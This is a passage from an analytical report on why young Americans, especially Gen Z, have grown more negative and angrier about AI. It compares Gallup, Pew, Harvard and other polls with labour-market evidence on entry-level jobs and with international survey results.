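| Risks and benefits are about equal | about 43% | 37% | about −6 | about 7 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 20% | 15% | −5 | about 5 |
| I trust work done without AI most | 64% | 69% | +5 | about 6 |
| I trust AI-assisted work most | 33% | 28% | −5 | about 6 |

Gallup does not publish margins of error for workers, so the last column assumes that about seven in ten Gen Z adults had a job. On that assumption, only the rise in workers who think the risks outweigh the benefits is well beyond sampling error, and the fall in those who see mainly benefits is borderline. The changes in trust are too small to be significant, and would be even if every Gen Z adult in the survey had answered. They also reflect a single shift from AI-assisted to unaided work, because hardly anyone in either year put most trust in AI alone.

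Gallup gave the share who saw greater risks as 36% in its 2025 report, but its 2026 report gives the 2025 figure as 37%. Gallup does not explain the one-point difference, which does not affect the conclusion. It may have recalculated the figure for a slightly different group, since a note under the 2025 chart describes the respondents as "Gen Z adults" and the 2026 note describes them as employed.

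A change in wording could matter more. In the 2025 report, the question is about "artificial intelligence in the workplace". In the 2026 report, the question mentions only artificial intelligence, and the answers refer to AI "in the workforce". Risks in the workplace include mistakes and leaked data, while the obvious risk to the workforce is that AI will replace people. If Gallup did change the question, workers worried about layoffs had more reason to choose "risks" in 2026, which could explain some of the 11-point rise.

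Gallup may have asked the same question and shortened it differently for the two charts. The 2026 report uses both words for this result in different places, which suggests that Gallup saw no difference between them. Publishing the two questionnaires would settle the matter. Workers probably became more negative, but the size of the change is less certain than the margins of error imply.

Neither survey asked respondents whether they feared losing a job to AI or failing to get one. In 2025, Gallup suggested that many workers might be thinking of the quality of AI's output. A year later, it discussed the result in the context of an uncertain labour market and AI's possible disruption of entry-level jobs. Both interpretations are guesses, because workers worried about errors and workers worried about redundancy would have given the same answer.

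### Polls that asked about jobs

The Harvard Institute of Politics asked about jobs directly in its *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), which surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 in November 2025, between Gallup's two surveys. Of those surveyed, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing to other countries and 31% for immigration. On a separate question, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more, while most of the rest expected no change or were unsure. Some young people therefore see AI as a threat without expecting to lose out themselves.

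In the Harvard poll, 52% of young adults said they trusted AI for school and work tasks. That can be consistent with Gallup's result, because Gallup asked only which kind of work people trusted more. The 69% who chose unaided work would include anyone who trusts both kinds but trusts unaided work slightly more.

Fear of job losses has grown quickly. Park reported that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a separate series with Bentley University, covered expectations for the next ten years. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share expecting more fell from 14% to 5%. Both polls also found young adults more negative about AI in general.

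Young adults used to worry less about jobs than middle-aged people, but now they worry about as much. In Pew's 2026 poll, 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 expected fewer jobs, almost the same share as among under-30s.

The research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 adults aged 18 to 34 for Axios' *Youth poll* in the summer of 2026, and 27% said that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios noted that research puts the actual share of job losses from AI lower. The 27% can be far higher than the share of workers who lost jobs to AI, because many people can know about the same layoff. If three in every thousand workers had lost their jobs to AI, and everyone knew 100 workers, about a quarter of people would know at least one who had. Respondents may also be wrong about why an acquaintance lost a job.

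Worries about AI also affect what students choose to study. In October 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,800 college students for the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% had given at least "a fair amount" of thought to changing their field of study because of AI, including 14% who had given it "a great deal". Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that the total was 42% among students on bachelor's degrees and 56% among those on shorter associate degrees. Overall, 16% of students said they had already switched.

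These figures are less reliable than those from Gallup's Gen Z surveys, because the students came from an opt-in panel. Some of the students were also as old as 59. And a student who reconsiders a major because of AI could be moving towards the technology, for example from history to data science.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists. They analysed monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into fifths. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

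From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

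About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, and total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, so the gap does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, according to usage data from the AI company Anthropic, people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist their own work.

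Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested other explanations by adjusting for several characteristics of occupations. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
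| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last two figures are not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Education is also hard to separate from exposure to AI. Graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing the most and least exposed fifths largely means comparing graduates' jobs with other people's. Anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI.

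But adjusting for education could also remove some of AI's real effect. If AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, it should affect graduates first. The economists therefore treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. They also found that young workers lost ground in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

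Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic in 2020, and part of their later decline only reversed that gain. But by November 2022 they were back at about their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years after that.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies showing weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, starting in 2022. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that employment had declined more in exposed occupations, but only among younger workers. They concluded that AI had so far only slightly affected the overall unemployment rate.

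### Layoffs, hiring and graduates

Studies of the whole labour market have found much less. Researchers from Yale's Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing a little faster this time, but the change began before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, reports no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

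Announced layoffs attributed to AI also look small relative to the labour market. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026.

The monthly count has also been erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted a record 38,579 attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Companies decide what reason to give for a layoff, so the count depends partly on how they choose to talk about AI. It also leaves out reduced graduate recruitment, the effect that matters most to people looking for a first job, because a company that stops recruiting has no job cuts to announce.

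In April, Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated that AI's total effect over the previous year was about 16,000 fewer jobs a month, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. By June, Goldman's estimate was about 11,000 fewer a month in the industries AI affects. AI has also created jobs, mostly in building data centres, though few of them would suit a graduate who had hoped to work in marketing. In December, Lichtenberg reported Goldman's estimate that construction jobs linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 more than the industry's general trend since 2022.

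Goldman's findings on young workers have changed over time. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a slight link across industries between AI adoption and unemployment among workers under 30, but said that the unemployment rate for young technology workers had returned to the sector's overall rate. By December, the rate for young technology workers was above the sector's again. In August, the bank still described AI's impact as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes a Goldman economist as later saying that it had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

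Recent graduates are having a hard time, whatever the cause. The New York Fed put their unemployment rate at about 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.3% in the previous quarter. It put their underemployment rate, the share working in jobs that don't normally require a degree, at 42.5%. In the first quarter of 2026, when Gallup ran its survey, unemployment was still 5.7% and underemployment was 41.5%, as Quartz (2026) reported.

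*The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, reports that recent graduates usually had a lower unemployment rate than workers as a whole in the 1990s and early 2000s. The post finds students' fear of the job market exaggerated but the underlying changes real. The numbers are consistent with both judgments, since more than nine in ten recent graduates in the labour force have a job, but a large minority do not have the kind of job they studied for.

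### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies look at different groups. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. An 11% fall in that exposed group would reduce total employment by only about 0.6%, which a study of the whole labour market could easily miss. The Yale researchers described their work as complementing studies of early-career workers, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, themselves report no economy-wide job losses.

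Researchers also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Layoff counts would show little even if AI were closing off entry-level jobs, because employers can shrink a team by leaving vacancies unfilled. Goldman calls the current labour market "low-hire, low-fire", which protects people who have jobs but makes it hard for others to find one. The bank's economists note that new unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest since the series began (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

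The choice of data matters too. The Stanford economists' sample of ADP records includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, and exposed occupations make up more of it than of the country's workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the government survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two datasets matched closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference, but the 19% figure is still a poor guide to the country as a whole.

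Researchers who agree that young people in AI-exposed jobs have fallen behind still disagree about why. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes this to weak hiring in general, because young graduates are struggling to find work across industries, not only in those most exposed to AI. The information sector, which has been losing jobs, employs just 2.3% of young graduates.

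Past recessions suggest that general weakness in the job market could by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public employment data to compare exposed industries with others, for workers aged 22 to 24 and for those aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, employment of the younger group had fallen about 16% in exposed industries relative to others, after subtracting the same comparison for the older group. Using the same method, Meng and Chen found relative losses of 15% to 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them.

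Generative AI like ChatGPT did not exist during either recession, so a gap of this size can arise without it. But in those recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers as well as young ones, whereas this time it seems to have held up for older workers. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether AI caused the recent decline.

Remote work is another candidate. Economists at the New York Fed argue that firms avoid hiring beginners into remote teams because it is harder to train them from a distance. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–19 and 3.7% in 2022–25, and one of the economists told CBS News that remote work explained "the bulk" of the rise. (These rates are lower than the 5.7% for recent graduates partly because they cover a different age range and several years.)

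The payroll data support this explanation less strongly. Adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap between exposed and other occupations only slightly, from 18 points to 15, and young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. Researchers using online career profiles found that remote work mattered much more. AI and remote work may also reinforce each other, since both affect office jobs, and firms that adopted one were more likely to adopt the other.

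AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations. The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is largest where AI does the work instead of assisting with it, a pattern the other explanations do not predict. We don't know how much of the 19% is due to AI, and the evidence is consistent with a fairly small share.

### Whether job prospects explain the anger

According to Axios, Hrynowski suggested that anger is rising because AI is worsening job prospects for entry-level workers. Young people who believe this could be angry even if AI had little to do with weak hiring. The employment data are therefore better evidence of whether such anger is justified than of whether it exists.

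Young adults became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs at about the same time as Gen Z became angrier about AI. In the Bentley University polls, the share of young adults expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026, and Gallup found a nine-point rise in anger over a similar period. Graduate unemployment also rose in the last months of 2025, shortly before Gallup's second survey. The oldest members of Gen Z, whom Hrynowski described as the angriest, are the most likely to be looking for work or worrying about keeping it, although they may already have been the angriest in 2025.

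Losing job opportunities to AI can explain only part of the increase in anger. In the payroll data, the jobs missing from exposed occupations amount to about 12% of the 22-to-25 age group's employment in 2022. That age group covers four of Gen Z's sixteen birth years, so the missing jobs would affect about 3% of the generation. Most of the gap had opened by the summer of 2025. If each missing job made one person angry, the gap's growth since then would have added less than one percentage point to the share of Gen Z who are angry. One missing vacancy can disappoint dozens of applicants, so more people will have felt the effect. But much of the new anger probably came from people who had not missed out on a job because of AI, including some who were still at school.

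They may have been reacting to predictions. Lichtenberg recalls that in May 2025, two months after Gallup's first survey, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) says that alarming headlines and forecasts are "clearly influencing" attitudes to AI. That seems likely, since even a student who has never applied for a job can be angry at a company that says it is building a replacement for entry-level workers. However, the article cites no research that tests the claim.

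Anger at AI could also be part of broader discontent. In the Harvard poll, only 13% of young Americans thought the country was heading in the right direction. In the Generation Lab poll, 48% rated the economy as poor and 78% thought finding a job would be difficult. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Axios that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". If young people blame AI for a weak job market, Hrynowski could be right about what angers them even if employers have cut back mainly for other reasons.

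People aged 30 to 64 are just as likely as the young to expect job losses, so fear of those losses does not explain why the young in particular would be angry. Hrynowski told Axios that someone in mid-career may play around with AI without feeling as threatened as Gen Z does. That is plausible, but Gallup asked only Gen Z about anger, so its surveys cannot show whether older people feel differently. Mid-career workers may also underestimate the threat. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that, among workers who had lost jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over were suffering most.

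Gallup could begin to test the jobs explanation with its existing data by checking whether workers who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits are angrier than other workers of the same age. For a stronger test, Gallup would need to ask respondents whether they had recently looked for work, how the search had gone and what they blamed for any difficulty.

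## Whether other polls found the same change

Other polls, using different questions and samples, also found young Americans becoming more negative about AI. The Pew Research Center asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In a yearly poll about business and society, Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows the answers of adults under 30, taken from Park's report of the Pew results and Gallup's report of the Bentley results.

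| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 47% |

In the latest year, concern rose by eight points in Pew's poll and the belief that AI does more harm than good rose by 11 in the Bentley poll. Gallup's nine-point rise in anger among Gen Z falls between them.

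Pew's poll is the better check on Gallup because Pew has its own panel of respondents. It surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, mostly online but with some telephone interviews, so it could include people whom Gallup's web-only survey would miss. The margin of error was 1.8 points for all adults but probably about five points for those under 30, given that it was 4.3 points for that age group in Pew's larger February survey. A change between two years would then need to be about seven points to be statistically significant. The eight-point rises in 2025 and 2026 are each slightly above that threshold, and the 16-point rise over both years is well above it.

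Pew's 2021 question was slightly different in that it described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures (Pew Research Center, 2026). This difference hardly affects the comparison, because concern has risen even more since December 2022 than since 2021.

The large fall in excitement that Gallup found could produce the kind of change Pew found, even though Gallup also found that anxiety about AI stayed level. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so a student who felt both equally in 2025 and then lost the excitement would have moved to "more concerned" without becoming more worried.

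Questions that make people choose between a good feeling and a bad one can also hide mixed views. For its global research, Gallup tested a question asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and found that the answers were complicated. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the same people often feel both excited and nervous. Pew offers a third option for people with mixed feelings, which about a third of adults under 30 chose in 2026.

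The Bentley poll is a less independent check because it uses the Gallup Panel, which also supplied respondents for the Gen Z surveys. If panel members who dislike AI became more willing to answer questions about it, both sets of results would exaggerate the change. Gallup's article on the poll gives no dates or sample size, so it is hard to tell whether the 11-point rise is statistically significant. If weighting reduced the poll's precision as much as it did in the Gen Z surveys, a change would need to be about 12 points to be significant with 300 adults under 30 each year, or about eight points with 600. The 20-point rise since 2024 would be significant in either case.

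Neither Pew nor Bentley asked about anger, so the evidence that it has grown comes only from Gallup's Gen Z surveys. The Pew and Bentley polls do support Gallup's broader finding that young people's views of AI have worsened.

### A change that began before 2025

Gallup first asked Gen Z about these emotions in March 2025, which can make the change look more sudden than it was. Pew found that the share of young adults who were more concerned than excited was already eight points higher in August 2024 than in 2021, and 16 points higher by June 2025. If concern never fell between those surveys, between a third and two-thirds of the 24-point rise since 2021 had happened by Gallup's first survey. The Bentley poll also recorded a nine-point rise between 2024 and 2025.

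The largest jump in Pew's figures, from 29% to 42%, came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so many respondents had probably not tried it.

The membership of Pew's under-30 group also changed over those years. In 2021 it included many people born before 1997, who are too old for Gen Z. By June 2026 about five of its twelve birth years had been replaced, and nearly everyone in it belonged to Gen Z. Some of the long-term rise may therefore have come from more sceptical people entering the group rather than from people changing their minds. This turnover could explain little of the rise in a single year, because only one of the twelve birth years is replaced each year.

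Older Americans became wary sooner. The next table shows the share of each age group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Among people aged 30 to 49, concern rose 17 points, 14 of them by 2023. Among those aged 65 and over, it was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023. Young adults' concern kept growing after 2023, so their apparent turn against AI is partly a matter of catching up with older adults, who were already concerned.

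In 2023 they were 17 points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about AI, but by 2026 they were eight points more likely. About half of that change came from the older group, whose concern fell by 12 points. Pew's analysis does not explain the fall. People that age may have found AI less disruptive or more useful than they expected.

The Bentley poll shows a similar reversal. In 2023, 30% of young adults thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. In 2026 the figures were 47% and 39%. Among all adults, Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened, while Pew found concern almost unchanged since 2023. Both polls found that young adults have become more negative since 2024.

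### The most negative adults, but not the most negative teenagers

Pew asked a different question in February 2026, shortly before and during the first days of Gallup's survey of Gen Z. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 14% expected a positive one. In the older age groups, 35% to 39% expected a negative effect. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to think AI would be bad for them personally (37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups).

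Some of the age gap exists because older people were less sure. About a fifth of those aged 65 and over said they did not know how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of the under-30s. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of young adults and 44% of the oldest group expected a negative effect, which shrinks the gap from 13 points to eight. Young adults were no more likely than older people to say that AI was advancing too quickly, with between 61% and 65% of every age group saying so.

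Teenagers gave Pew much more hopeful answers. According to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years and 15% a negative one. For society, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one.

These answers are compatible with the decline, because they describe teenagers' views at one moment, and those views may have been even more positive before. But they are evidence against describing the whole generation as hostile to AI. Gallup found in 2025 that school students were far less anxious than Gen Z adults, and Pew's results suggest that the two groups' views still differed widely. Teenagers may have less reason to worry because they are not yet looking for full-time work. They may also be more optimistic in general about what the world will be like in 20 years.

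### American, Western or general among the young

Americans of all ages are unusually wary of AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 16% in South Korea and 50% in the United States, which only Italy matched, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

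Gallup's newest global survey, sponsored by Microsoft, also puts the United States among the most negative countries. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. In 34 of them, more adults reported positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Begeek reports that 74% of Americans felt worried about AI and only 36% thought it would mainly help their country, compared with 77% of people in Singapore who had heard of AI.

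Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in results that show optimism, but that does not explain why Americans answered so differently from Singaporeans.

Gallup calls the combination of frequent AI use and high worry in rich Western countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), said the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. He told Gault, in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), that results from larger European countries such as Germany and France were still missing.

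GZERO Media (2026) described a poll in which Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, the UK and Germany. Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most positive. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a new Pew survey of 37 countries found concern to be especially widespread in high-income ones. But wealth alone cannot be the reason, since people in Singapore and South Korea, which are also rich, are comparatively relaxed about AI.

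These national figures combine all ages, so they could hide large differences among young people. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) is more useful because it compares members of Gen Z. The table shows how many of them called the dangers of AI "very serious". The European figures, except Italy's, come from Trellis, a sustainability news site that covered the same poll.

| Country | Gen Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" |
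|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| India | 40% |
| Indonesia | 39% |
| South Africa | 39% |
| Germany | 24% |
| Spain | 20% |
| France | 18% |
| Sweden | 18% |
| Netherlands | 16% |
| China | 13% |
| Italy | 13% |
| Japan | 12% |
| Thailand | 12% |

Young Americans and young Indians are tied as the most worried about AI, and young people in Western Europe are much less worried. The worry is therefore not shared across the West or among young people everywhere. Italian adults were as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, yet few young Italians think the dangers are very serious.

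Pew's result for India seems to conflict with GlobeScan's, since only 19% of Indian adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Both results can be right, because a person may think AI is dangerous and still expect more good than harm from it. The difference could also come from the respondents' ages or from how each pollster found them. A high figure on GlobeScan's question therefore does not necessarily mean that young people dislike AI.

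YouGov found that people aged 18 to 29 were more worried about what AI would do to their careers in English-speaking countries than in Western Europe. Between 40% and 49% were worried in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, compared with 23% to 38% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The United States was the only country where the worried clearly outnumbered the unworried. However, The Next Web (2026) cites a European Commission survey of 18 countries in which fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less-educated people.

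In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, gives it as 15,925. Young people in the United States, Canada and the UK showed the least interest in AI. Only 20% of them used it at least once a day, close to the 22% in Gallup's survey of American Gen Z. The figure was almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy.

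That study looked mainly at friendship, loneliness and AI companions. It is weak evidence about mood, because young people who rarely use AI may lack interest in it rather than dislike it. It does show that attitudes can vary widely even among users. Among young people with an AI companion, almost half of Australians rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of Poles.

Together, the surveys suggest that strong worry about AI is more common among young Americans than among young Europeans, with young people in other English-speaking countries in between. They provide less evidence about the change since 2025, because GlobeScan's, YouGov's and Gallup's figures show where young people are worried at one time, and a country with little worry could still have seen a steep rise.

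### Whether young Americans are gloomy about everything

Young Americans have become pessimistic about their country as well as about AI. In spring 2026 the Harvard Institute of Politics surveyed 2,018 people aged 18 to 29. Only 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 59% thought it was on the wrong track. Fifteen percent trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time, the lowest share in more than 25 years of Harvard's polling. About one in four felt hopeful about the nation's future, down from 55% in 2021 (Selker, 2026, *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction*).

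Hope fell over the same five years in which Pew found a 24-point rise in concern about AI. People who expect the country's leaders to handle everything badly have good reason to expect them to handle AI badly too.

The details offer some support for this explanation. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), young people were much less gloomy about their own lives than about the country. Of those surveyed, 28% expected to end up better off than their parents and 25% worse off, and 52% described their household as at least comfortable. Similarly, more of them expected AI to harm society than to harm them personally. But people of all ages often judge the country more harshly than their own circumstances, so the similarity may mean little.

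Diego-Rosell raised a similar possibility about the United States, Egypt and Palestine, that people who already live with a lot of worry or stress may react more negatively to a new technology. He also said that Gallup's data could not separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else. Worry was also high in the Netherlands and New Zealand, which are not in crisis.

General gloom is a less convincing explanation for the changes between Gallup's two Gen Z surveys, because respondents became more negative on some questions and less negative on others. A darker mood should have raised anxiety along with anger, but anxiety did not rise. Fewer respondents expected AI to hurt their critical thinking, and more students expected to know how to use it. This mix suggests that respondents were reacting at least partly to AI itself.

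Older Americans' answers are also evidence against the idea that the change in Gen Z's views of AI simply reflects a worsening national mood. In Pew's latest year of data, concern about AI rose by only two points among all adults, which is within the margin of error, and fell among people aged 50 to 64. Politics and prices affect older people too, so the national mood could explain the change only if it had worsened mainly among the young.

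Harvard's figures cannot show whether it did so in the months that matter. In both November 2025 and spring 2026, 13% of Harvard's respondents saw the country heading in the right direction, and Gallup's second survey fell between those two polls. The spring poll also began three weeks after Gallup had finished, when American military operations in Iran were worrying respondents, and 17% named war, the military or Iran as the national issue that concerned them most.

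Fear of AI may contribute to pessimism about the economy as well as result from it. In the Harvard poll, 70% of students at four-year colleges expected their class to have difficulty finding permanent jobs, and some of them may have blamed AI for that.

### Distrust carried over from social media

Hrynowski's suggestion that social media taught young people to distrust AI is plausible, especially since some of the same companies make both.

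The most relevant figures come from the Bentley poll, where the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Among all adults, that share fell only from 31% to 27%. The share of adults under 30 with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

This is weaker support for Hrynowski's idea than it first appears, because in 2025 young adults trusted businesses almost exactly as much as other Americans did. They had already spent years on Instagram and TikTok by then, so if growing up with social media had made them especially suspicious of AI companies, the difference should have appeared. Something seems to have lowered their trust during the following year. Old distrust could still have played a part if events that year, such as aggressive promotion of AI products, reminded young people of what they disliked about social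 media.

The question is also about "businesses" in general, including banks, hospitals and employers as well as technology companies. Because it is about their use of AI, a person who had come to dislike AI for any reason might answer more negatively without thinking less of the companies.

Comparisons between countries also complicate the social media explanation. In the 16-country study, 72% of young people said they spent time scrolling through short posts and videos, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. Young people in Italy and Spain use much the same apps as Americans but are far less likely to call AI's dangers very serious. Social media could explain the American figure only if it had made Americans more distrustful than Europeans, which is possible, but none of these surveys measured it.

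### How to separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to ask the same young people how several other things make them feel, using the same list of emotions. Suppose a survey covered AI, social media, electric cars and the federal government in two successive years. If anger rose about equally towards all four, the most likely cause would be general gloom. If it rose towards AI and social media but not electric cars, that would suggest distrust of technology companies. If it rose only towards AI, young people would probably be reacting to AI itself or to what they had heard about it.

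Harvard's November 2025 poll already has data for a simpler test, because it asked the same respondents about the direction of the country and about AI as a threat to their job prospects. If those who thought the country was on the wrong track were no more likely than others to see AI as a threat, the argument that general gloom explains views of AI would be much weaker. A strong link would be harder to interpret, since poor job prospects could cause both answers.

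Following the same people over time would help with that problem. If they lost faith in the country before they turned against AI, pessimism would be a more plausible cause than if the order were reversed. Members of Gallup's and Pew's panels can answer many surveys over several years, so both organisations may already have some of the data needed.

An experiment could test distrust of companies more directly. Researchers could describe the same AI tutor to everyone, and tell a random half that a large technology company had built it and the other half that a public university had. If young people were much angrier about the company's version, and older people were not, then young people would be objecting at least partly to who controls AI. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether that objection was growing.

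## How the survey was used in news of a backlash against AI

In April 2026, reporters covered Gallup's survey as a story about how Gen Z felt about AI. By late May, after graduates at several universities had booed speakers who praised AI, journalists were citing the survey as evidence of a public backlash.

### The first reports

On April 9, reporters had two accounts of the same data. Gallup's headline described "steady" use and climbing skepticism, while the Walton Family Foundation announced growing "resentment" and stagnating use. The foundation's press release also referred to "outright anger", although the 31% it described included people who agreed, but not strongly, that AI made them angry. The foundation claimed that students were becoming more skeptical about AI in the classroom but gave no figure. It also reported that fewer than 20% of Gen Z would choose AI over a person for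 tutoring, financial advice or customer service, a result missing from Gallup's report.

The first news stories were closer to Gallup's tone. The New York Times headline, *Half of Gen Z Uses AI, but Their Feelings Are Souring*, mentioned both use and mood. Axios reported the steady use and gave the margin of error. The 74, in the story that Route Fifty republished, was blunter, describing young people as "downright mad at" AI.

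Axios, The 74 and The New York Times all linked the change in mood to fears about entry-level jobs. Hrynowski gave that explanation to Axios and The 74, calling it a working theory. According to The Jerusalem Post, The New York Times also interviewed him and reported a similar explanation. The survey did not ask respondents why they were angry, but a reader who saw the same explanation in three places could easily have taken it for one of the survey's findings.

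Reports differed on whether young people were using AI more. Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026) began by reporting that "slightly more" of them used it, then quoted Gallup's view that use was "plateauing". Gizmodo put the plateau in its headline. In July, Stewart and Tanner wrote that Gen Z's use "has risen". Each description fits the four-point change in weekly use, which was within the margin of error.

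### Boos at the graduations

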